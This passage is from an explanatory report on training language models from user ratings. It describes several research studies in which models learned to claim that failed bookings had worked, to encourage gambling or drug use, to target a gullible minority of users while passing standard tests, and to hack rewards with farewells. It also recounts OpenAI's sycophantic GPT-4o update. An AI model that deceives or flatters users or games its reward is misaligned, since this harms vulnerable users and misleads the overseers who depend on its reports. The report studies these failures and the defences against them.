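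With single ratings, the cancelling has to happen across many answers. Suppose again that each answer contains ten claims, each with a 3% chance of being wrong, and that users press thumbs-down whenever there is an error. A wrong claim always appears in a disliked answer. A correct claim appears in a liked answer 76% of the time and in a disliked one 24% of the time, when at least one of the other nine claims is wrong. If the same claim recurs in thousands of answers, the pushes on it add up to a clear difference between right and wrong. This can work for common misconceptions or habits of style, but not for the notice period in one tenant's agreement, which may never come up again.

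Running code can provide finer labels without asking anyone. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO and supplements the label for a whole program with feedback from running its individual functions. Software can't test a sentence about a rental agreement in a comparable way unless it has the agreement to check the sentence against.

### Learning from the next message

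*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used complaints in users' follow-up messages to build the pairs that DPO needs. The researchers had GPT-4 look for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in 148,715 WildChat conversations, using criteria derived from earlier work on conversations with thumbs ratings. About 12.8% of the conversations contained such a sign. Dissatisfied messages outnumbered satisfied ones by 3.4 to 1, almost the reverse of the ratio among Claude's thumbs ratings. GPT-4's agreement with human experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

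For each complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted. In one version of the dataset, the rejected answer in each pair was the one the user had complained about, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer with the summary as an instruction. In the other version, the model being trained wrote both answers but was given the summary only for the preferred one, and GPT-4 removed pairs in which the preferred answer did not fit the user's wishes better than the rejected one. Shi and colleagues compared training on each version with training on UltraFeedback prompts, for which GPT-4 alone chose the best of several new answers. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

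| Model | Before | GPT-4's answers, users' feedback | GPT-4's answers, GPT-4's choice | Own answers, users' feedback | Own answers, GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% | 29.0% | 27.2% |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% | 42.6% | 38.3% |

Models trained with users' feedback scored higher in five of the six comparisons, usually by about two points. Most of the improvement over the original models did not depend on the feedback. Phi 3, for example, gained 10.6 points from GPT-4's answers with users' feedback and 8.2 without it. The two datasets also have different prompts, so the feedback may not explain even the remaining difference. The pairs have the same problem as the vegan recipe, because the preferred answer can reflect a wish the user had not yet expressed.

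Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without pairs and labels altogether. Their method works in three steps:

1. The model computes the probability of each token in the original answer, given the conversation so far.
2. It computes the same probabilities again, this time with the user's next message added to the prompt.
3. Training raises the tokens that became more likely on the second reading and lowers those that became less likely.

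The size of each push is the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. If the tenant replies that her agreement says three months, not two, the probability of "two" might fall from 60% to 10%, a push of log(0.1/0.6) = −1.8. The sentence about the rent would keep roughly the same probability and get a push near zero. Her message thus helps locate the error, which a thumbs-down does not, even though she never marked a passage.

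Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with real models. When the user asked for a friendly email to be made more formal, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative pushes. When the next message was an unrelated arithmetic problem, the pushes were close to zero throughout. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the method finds the right words.

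One training set contained about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations in which the user had written a further message. Another contained the same number of WildChat conversations chosen at random. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Before | After training on WildFeedback | After training on random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
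| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and even smaller when the conversations are not selected for containing feedback. Among the other models, the smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard prompts, and two versions of Olmo 3 mostly improved by a point or less. The old answers in the data, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, cannot explain the gains. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

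The method depends on how well the model can infer what a message implies about its earlier answer, which may be why the smaller model had mixed results. It also doesn't check whether the user is right. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it does not distinguish benign from hostile feedback, and that users could steer a continually learning model towards unsafe behaviour. Honest mistakes could also do harm. If the summary gave the correct notice period but the tenant misremembered it, her reply could make the correct figure less likely on the second reading, and training would then push the model away from it.

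## Simulated users: what training on ratings can teach a model

A model that learns from ratings also learns from raters who are mistaken or easily flattered. Studying this with real people is hard and ethically problematic, because researchers would have to find people who are easily swayed, train a model on their ratings and see whether it gave them harmful advice. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person and rate answers as that person would, so no real person is exposed to the harmful advice. The researchers decide which users are easily swayed, and they know the truth of each case, such as whether a flight booking went through. Simulation is also cheap, and *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses it in place of costly human studies.

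### Four settings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to find out what a model learns from thumbs ratings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a problem such as gambling and wants encouragement to carry on | Encourage the behaviour and leave out its consequences |
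| Booking | Asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Say that the booking had worked, talk the user out of it, or ignore the failure |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Reveals a political view while asking a question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

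The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that behaved well in nearly all these conversations before training. They used the same model to simulate the raters, except in the advice setting, where they used GPT-4o-mini. Each rater was given a short description of what the user wanted, such as "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and scored replies from 1 to 10. Real users leave most answers unrated, but the simulated users were bad at following instructions to do the same. The researchers therefore counted the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, and left out the rest. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising.

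Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. It also appeared in three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Training a model to imitate only the best-rated conversations gave similar results, so KTO is not the cause.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for bookings, because users can't see that the tool has failed. It is much less plausible for therapy, because many people would give a low rating to a chatbot that encouraged their gambling.

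### How a model can single out 2% of users

Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the simulated therapy users give high scores to replies that discouraged the harmful behaviour, while a susceptible minority, whom they call "gameable", still gave high scores to replies that encouraged it. Each conversation began with notes about the user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

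The ratings of the other 98% of users do not protect the 2%, because they penalise the model only for encouraging the 98% and do not depend on how it treats anyone else. As an invented example, suppose every user gives 9 to the kind of reply they want and 3 to the other kind. A model that discourages everyone gets an average score of 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 3 = 8.88, and one that encourages everyone gets 3.12. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the kind of reply it wants gets 9, the highest possible score.

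The gain from 8.88 to 9 is small, but the researchers' choice of training examples magnified it. In each round they took the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations. About three of the 160 would involve susceptible users. If the model discouraged all three users, they would give some of the lowest scores, and their conversations would probably be among the ten thumbs-down examples. Susceptible users would then account for 15% of the training examples, though only 2% of conversations involve them. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, point out that this kind of selection also lets a rare harmful reply into training whenever it scores well. Since the notes differ between the two groups, training can then change the model's behaviour towards only one of them.

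The clue to who is susceptible need not be an obvious one. In further tests, half the users were susceptible and the researchers varied what the model could see:

- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with notes about gullibility.
- When there were no notes and the first messages differed only subtly, the model had difficulty telling users apart after one message but not after two.
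- When the first messages were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

So even if a company deletes sensitive traits from its records, or unlinks ratings from user IDs as Anthropic does, a model might still infer those traits from the conversation.

### Why average scores and standard tests miss it

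If a model harms 2% of users and treats the rest well, its average satisfaction score goes up and only 2% of its conversations are harmful. Someone who reads 100 conversations chosen at random has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.98¹⁰⁰).

Standard tests are worse at detecting this behavior, because their prompts rarely describe a susceptible user. In one example, a trained model firmly advised against an illegal drug when the user asked about trying it, but recommended the drug when the same question followed two lines describing the user as dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues gave their models two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model, and even models trained only on susceptible users often scored no worse.

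A developer could ask the model the same question with different descriptions of the user and compare the replies. This works only if the developer thinks of a description that changes the replies, and few would think to mention a favourite colour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, which outside testers usually cannot do.

### Defences that partly worked

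The researchers first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up to 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a long list of principles and one that used the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the conversations that passed the filter looked mostly harmless, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones.

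In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked. Instead, the model learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, although its input included the failed bookings and its instructions were to treat hidden errors as deception.

Letting the model reason privately before it replied did not help either. After training, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

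### How closely simulated raters resemble people

The simulated users were instructed to want encouragement, so the experiments show what a model learns from such raters, not how many real people rate that way. Williams and colleagues accept this and argue that a small minority of such raters would be enough. They also concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that users then enjoy.

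In comparisons, simulated users have behaved and rated conversations differently from real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks. The models were more cooperative and more uniformly polite than the people. When GPT-5.1 rated the people's conversations, its overall scores were higher than the people's own by 18% of the scale. Such errors can go in either direction. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that an assistant was less successful with simulated users than with real people on the hardest tasks, and more successful on moderate ones.

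General leniency would not have affected the results of Williams and colleagues, because they kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations, and adding a point to every score would leave the same ones at the top and bottom. The results depend on whether simulated users rank replies in the same order as real people would, and even two simulators may disagree about that order. Eshuijs and colleagues had a newer Claude model repeat the ratings that a small Llama model had given on users' behalf. The two models' scores were within one point of each other only 12% of the time, and their rankings agreed moderately (0.57, where 1 means the same order). *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that models trained to play users gave ratings closer to real people's than models that were only instructed to play them, as in the therapy and booking experiments.

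None of these comparisons covers people asking for encouragement to gamble or take drugs. The closest evidence from real people is the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which participants gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in a quarrel. Those ratings point in the same direction as the simulated ones, but the stakes were lower. Williams and colleagues cite the experiments by Wen and colleagues as further support from real people, but later work found serious faults in how those models were trained. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests models on participants in the United States, Britain and India, and measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. It would be useful to run such a test on a model before and after training it on ratings.

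### How strong the training was

In the main experiments, the model was trained only on ratings, and training continued until its ratings stopped improving. A company would normally weigh ratings against other scores. The researchers also labelled an eighth of all conversations, whereas Google's programmers rated 2% of theirs. But companies have seen reward hacking when training on real users' reactions, so weaker optimisation pressure can also cause it.

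Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the therapy, advice and politics experiments with a different training method and 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their method compares five replies to the same prompt, so it can reinforce only what the model already tends to say. Half the simulated users were susceptible. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings.

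The wording of the instructions explains part of this. When the researchers told the model in the advice setting that it was a therapist, larger models were no longer worse. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they also seem better at detecting from someone's tone that they want approval. Safety training also mattered, since two medium-sized models without it exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest models that had it. The study did not test a 2% minority, and today's leading assistants are probably far larger than any of these models, so we can't infer from it whether they would resist.

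### When the model cannot tell users apart

A model can target users only if it has some information about what each one wants. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when it has very little of this information. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to give emotional support to simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the same kind of Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. Half of the posts were by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong.

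Before training, the model sided with about 34% of the people in the wrong. That figure rose by three to four points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of approval-seeking users in training, and did not rise when there were no such users. The model still distinguished between people in the wrong and people in the right as well as before, but it became more likely to side with both. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the effect. Among people in the wrong, endorsement rose by 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were at fault and by 13 points for those who did not ask.

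When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, it mostly tailored its answers to that goal. It sided with at least 96% of the people who asked for approval, whether or not they were in the wrong, and became stricter with people in the wrong who had other goals.

These results suggest that a small minority of approval-seeking users causes different kinds of harm depending on whether their wishes are visible to the model. If the rise in wrongful endorsement is proportional to their share of users, a 2% minority whose wishes stay hidden would raise it by less than one percentage point, spread over all users. If their wishes are visible, nearly all the harm falls on them. Features that let an assistant remember its users could therefore make it easier to target them. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy also missed the hidden effect. Zhang and colleagues recommend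 testing separately on people who are in the wrong and including requests for honesty.

### Malicious ratings and safeguards

Some raters mislead a model on purpose. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's ratings can plant lasting false content in a model trained on them, while barely changing its score on a general knowledge test. They call for auditing and for caution about training on unfiltered ratings.

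The simplest safeguard is to limit how much any one user's ratings can count in training. A company that unlinks ratings from accounts would have to apply the limit before doing so. The limit would not stop someone with many accounts, nor would it prevent targeting, where the harmful ratings come from many honest people who each rate a few answers. There seems to be no published test of how well such limits work.

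Reviewing rated conversations before training can catch false claims and openly harmful advice, even if a user approved them, but the filtering experiments show that a reviewer can miss subtle steering. Reviewers should therefore read conversations in which a thumbs-up conflicts with some other sign of quality, as well as a random sample.

Such signs can come from trusted sources, expert judgements or the assistant's own records. *Bait* (2026) proposes an automatic check that mixes plainly harmful answers in with the model's own. If a source of ratings scores the harmful answers higher on average, the method penalises learning from that group of ratings. This suits automated raters better than the public, because a company could hardly show users harmful answers on purpose. Records of what the assistant did are safer to use and harder to distort through flattery. In the booking setting, checking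 a log of failed bookings would reveal every false confirmation, including those that users had given a thumbs-up.

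## Live systems: Meta's trial and OpenAI's withdrawn update

BlenderBot 3x was an early test of training on real users' ratings. Meta built it in 2023 with feedback from the public launch of BlenderBot 3, whose users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 94,000 messages. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, crowdworkers judged 90% of a sample of liked messages to be good, compared with 83% of unrated ones and 53% of those that users had marked as nonsensical. A reward model trained only on users' ratings matched the crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts 80.7% of the time. One trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgements matched them 88.8% of the time, though testing against crowdworkers' verdicts favours that model. Meta trained BlenderBot 3x with both kinds of data, and crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its responses good, up from 85.3%. In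 a small sample of public conversations, the share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from about 57% to 71%. Some of this improvement may be due to the crowdworkers' judgements.

### Why Meta chose hearts

In 2025, Meta published a much larger trial on its Meta AI chatbot. Users can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues call this implicit feedback, but it is explicit by the usual definition, because people give hearts on purpose. The heart has no negative counterpart.

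The researchers could have used Meta AI's thumbs ratings instead. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They used retention as a proxy for long-term satisfaction, counting new users as retained if they were active again 8 to 14 days after their first day. They then compared retention with the reactions users gave on their first day, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts each user sent.

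| First-day reaction | Change in the odds of retention when the reaction is 10 percentage points more common |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

The odds are the chance that a user stays divided by the chance that they leave. If half of new users stay, raising the odds by 8% raises that share to 51.9%. Hearts were more strongly linked with retention than thumbs-up were, but thumbs-down were almost as strongly linked with users leaving. The researchers also preferred hearts because people tended to give them to encouraging, positive replies.

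These links don't show that more hearts make people stay, because someone who enjoys chatbots will probably both give hearts and come back. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference. If the measure is the share of a person's first-day replies that got a heart, it means one more heart for every ten replies, when the average is one per thousand. The largest gain in Meta's later trial was 0.028 percentage points. Even if the whole association were causal, a gain of that size would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%.

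### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. The model's input is the prompt, the reply and up to ten earlier turns. They trained it on a million examples, of which a tenth were replies with hearts and the rest were replies without, counted as negatives. On 5,000 later conversations, its AUROC was 0.85, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen reply with a heart above a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time.

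The model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the researchers expected it to be useful only for improving tone or style. They tried filtering the training data to stop the model penalising justified refusals. This hardly helped, so they relied on a separate safety score instead.

They also tested whether a model trained on single labels can compare two answers to the same prompt. They randomly kept one answer from each pair in a public Anthropic preference dataset and labelled it liked or disliked. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. As in the tests of KTO on split pairs, the labelled answers were chosen at random, so users' own reactions may be harder to learn from.

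A reward model can also help a company decide whether to release a new version. Han and colleagues took ten versions of the assistant that Meta had already compared in A/B tests and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. The reward model's average score for a version's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave that version hearts in the A/B test. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is strong. Meta could therefore score a new version before launch and hold it back if users would probably give it fewer hearts.

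The researchers recommend using the score only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety, because it mainly captures positive tone. Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly to get heart reactions. A model trained on the score may learn to raise it in ways that users don't care about, which could also weaken the correlation.

### The three-way trial

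For the trial, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a large Llama 3 model. For each training prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest score. The researchers used a helpfulness score based on annotators' preference pairs, a safety score and the heart score, each with its own set of prompts. In all three versions, the helpfulness score had a weight of 0.7 and the safety score a weight of 0.3. Only the weight of the heart score differed. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

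| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Increase in heart rate | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
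| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms. It means 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000, or about one more heart for every 3,600 replies. Under either version, more than 99.8% of replies got no heart, and the rate of hearts doesn't show what users thought of those replies.

The smaller gain, 9.7%, is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the researchers calculated it as if every prompt were independent. But Meta assigned users, not individual prompts, to versions, and some users may give hearts much more often than others. If this clustering increased the variance by as little as 17%, the 9.7% gain would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 28% gain would remain significant even if the variance were almost nine times as large.

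The heart model's average score rose by 18% with the lower weight and 33% with the higher one, so it correctly predicted the order of the three versions even after the score was used in training. Both live gains were smaller than the corresponding rises in the score, but the margins of error are wide enough that they could be equal.

Helpfulness scores fell by 4 to 5% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. But the helpfulness model was trained on preference pairs, so a difference between two scores can be converted into the probability that annotators would prefer one reply to the other. If the published averages are on the scale used in training, the loss of helpfulness was modest by this measure, with annotators preferring the reply from the version without heart training about 52% of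 the time against the lower-weight version and 56% against the higher-weight one.

Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Their average length stayed within 2% of the original. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. In the same kinds of conversation, Claude's users gave positive ratings to replies that a classifier had flagged as risky, so a company might want to check quality there with something other than users' reactions.

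### Why farewells earned hearts

Han and colleagues found clear reward hacking in the higher-weight version. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the assistant said goodbye each time and wished them a fantastic rest of the day. The lower-weight version showed a milder form of the problem. In one example, it replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting with the user.

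The cause is that many people use a heart to close a conversation that went well. In Meta's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Such a heart may be thanks for the whole conversation, but it is recorded against the last reply, which is often a farewell. The reward model then learns to score farewells highly, and the assistant learns to say goodbye. This is the problem of missing location again, except that the rating doesn't show where in a whole conversation, rather than in a single answer, the fault or merit lies.

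Farewells can account directly for only a small part of the 28% gain. If they were still twice as likely to receive a heart during the trial, raising their share of replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased the overall heart rate by only about 2%. The rest of the gain probably came from the warmer tone.

Shorter conversations could also have raised the heart rate, because Meta counted hearts per reply. Suppose people give one heart for every 1,000 replies, always at the end of a conversation. If conversations become a fifth shorter, people give one heart for every 800 replies, and the heart rate rises by 25% although nobody is more satisfied. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version without heart training, which may well have shortened conversations. Counting hearts per user would avoid this problem.

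The researchers limited the farewells by choosing a lower weight of 0.1. "Bye" still became almost three times as common, but they saw no repeated goodbyes. They suggest it would be better to reward a high heart score only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn a reward when a user was leaving anyway, but not in reply to a greeting.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Employees called the new version HH and the one it replaced GG, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). This *New York Times* investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

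| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases GG |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to roll out HH |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account |

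A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Changing it is much quicker than replacing the model, so a changed prompt served as a stopgap.

Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT flattered them. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, recalls that she asked for feedback on an outline and was told her material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

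OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how ChatGPT uses memory (what it retains from a user's earlier conversations) and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

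OpenAI has not published the weights of these rewards, but an invented example shows how individually harmless changes can cause a problem together. If the main reward scores an honest reply 0.2 points higher than a flattering one, and a new reward scores the flattering reply 0.15 higher, the honest reply still scores 0.05 higher overall. If a further change adds another 0.15 to the flattering reply's score, that reply scores 0.10 higher than the honest one, and training starts to make flattery more common.

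### Why good results led to a bad launch

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The results of its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, were generally good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In the A/B test, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

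Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Similarly, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic chatbot.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting this fault. OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs ratings, which are among its usual measures in such tests. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should get more of them whether its answers are more accurate or more flattering. A rise in the up-share would therefore confirm that the training had worked, but not that the answers had improved. A company deciding whether to release a model needs at least one measure that it did not use as a reward.

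Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy in HH. The accounts could both be accurate if the team's discussion never became part of the formal review. That would mean OpenAI had identified the fault before launch but had no procedure for acting on it.

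The complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw the update also came from a self-selected group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may have disliked flattery more than most people do. The average user may therefore have preferred HH throughout, as the A/B test suggested, and OpenAI may still have been right to withdraw it. The flattery was also easy to notice because it affected users in general. If the model had flattered only a susceptible 2% of users, as in some of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI would probably have received far fewer complaints.

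### How much of the sycophancy was due to ratings

OpenAI's explanations have varied in emphasis. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its 2 May account described a combination of changes. The *New York Times* investigation is the most direct, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

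None of these accounts includes a test that isolates the effect of the ratings. OpenAI has not reported training the same model without the thumbs reward and comparing the two, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

There is some evidence that ratings were not the only cause. After the withdrawal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG, the March version that OpenAI had just restored. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain GG's sycophancy. However, in its first explanation, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models, so it may have used them in some other way before. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the company apparently hadn't used the ratings as a reward earlier,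 since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. He also suspected that the memory feature contributed. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Goldman reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the withdrawal. The earlier version told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the later version told it to be direct and avoid flattery. If the claim is accurate, the earlier prompt encouraged the model to imitate its users while the new reward encouraged it to please them.

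Outside researchers doubted there was a quick solution. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes in how companies develop and train models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company's guidelines for its models already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. He warned that training a model against sycophancy could lead it to avoid only the obvious kind. Something partly similar happened in Meta's trial, where a lower weight on hearts removed the conspicuous repeated goodbyes, but "bye" remained almost three times as common as before.

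### What OpenAI has said since

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launch, give more weight to experts' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These promises mostly concern the decision to launch a model, and they don't commit OpenAI to removing users' ratings from training.

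OpenAI has been less specific about training. It first said it would revise how it uses feedback, in order to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. OpenAI did not explain in the post what had changed or whether thumbs ratings were still used as a reward. It added that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

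Return rates probably don't protect well against sycophancy, since HH reportedly did well on daily returns. Measuring over months might help if people tire of flattery or learn that it misled them. But some people may keep returning because they enjoy being flattered, and a return rate doesn't distinguish them from people who got good advice.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's training and safety, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations likely to provoke sycophancy, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

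These live figures come from a random sample of replies, so they avoid the selection bias of voluntary ratings. They also measure sycophancy directly, which approval ratings cannot do. But they depend on how the scoring defined sycophancy. If OpenAI used similar scoring in training and in the later tests, the model may partly have learned to avoid what the scoring detects, which is the risk Adler described. An independent panel could check for this by reading some of the same conversations.

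OpenAI still trains part of the system on users' reactions. ChatGPT with GPT-5 included a router, a program that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals including when users switched models by hand, how often they preferred each model's replies, and measured correctness. Because the router only chooses which model answers, training it on users' preferences can reward flattery only if one model flatters more than the other.

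Users' reactions have continued to affect OpenAI's product decisions. Some people found GPT-5 colder than its predecessor and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. Customers can now choose among several personalities for ChatGPT. This may suit people who want different tones, but it also lets people who like agreement choose an assistant that agrees with them more.

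OpenAI's published tests of new models in 2026 use ratings in a safer way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both include a section on hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. OpenAI had also tested GPT‑5.3 and GPT‑5.5 on such cases. A new model can't do well on such a test simply by being more likeable, as long as evaluators check its claims for accuracy.

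### What a trial and an account of a failure can establish

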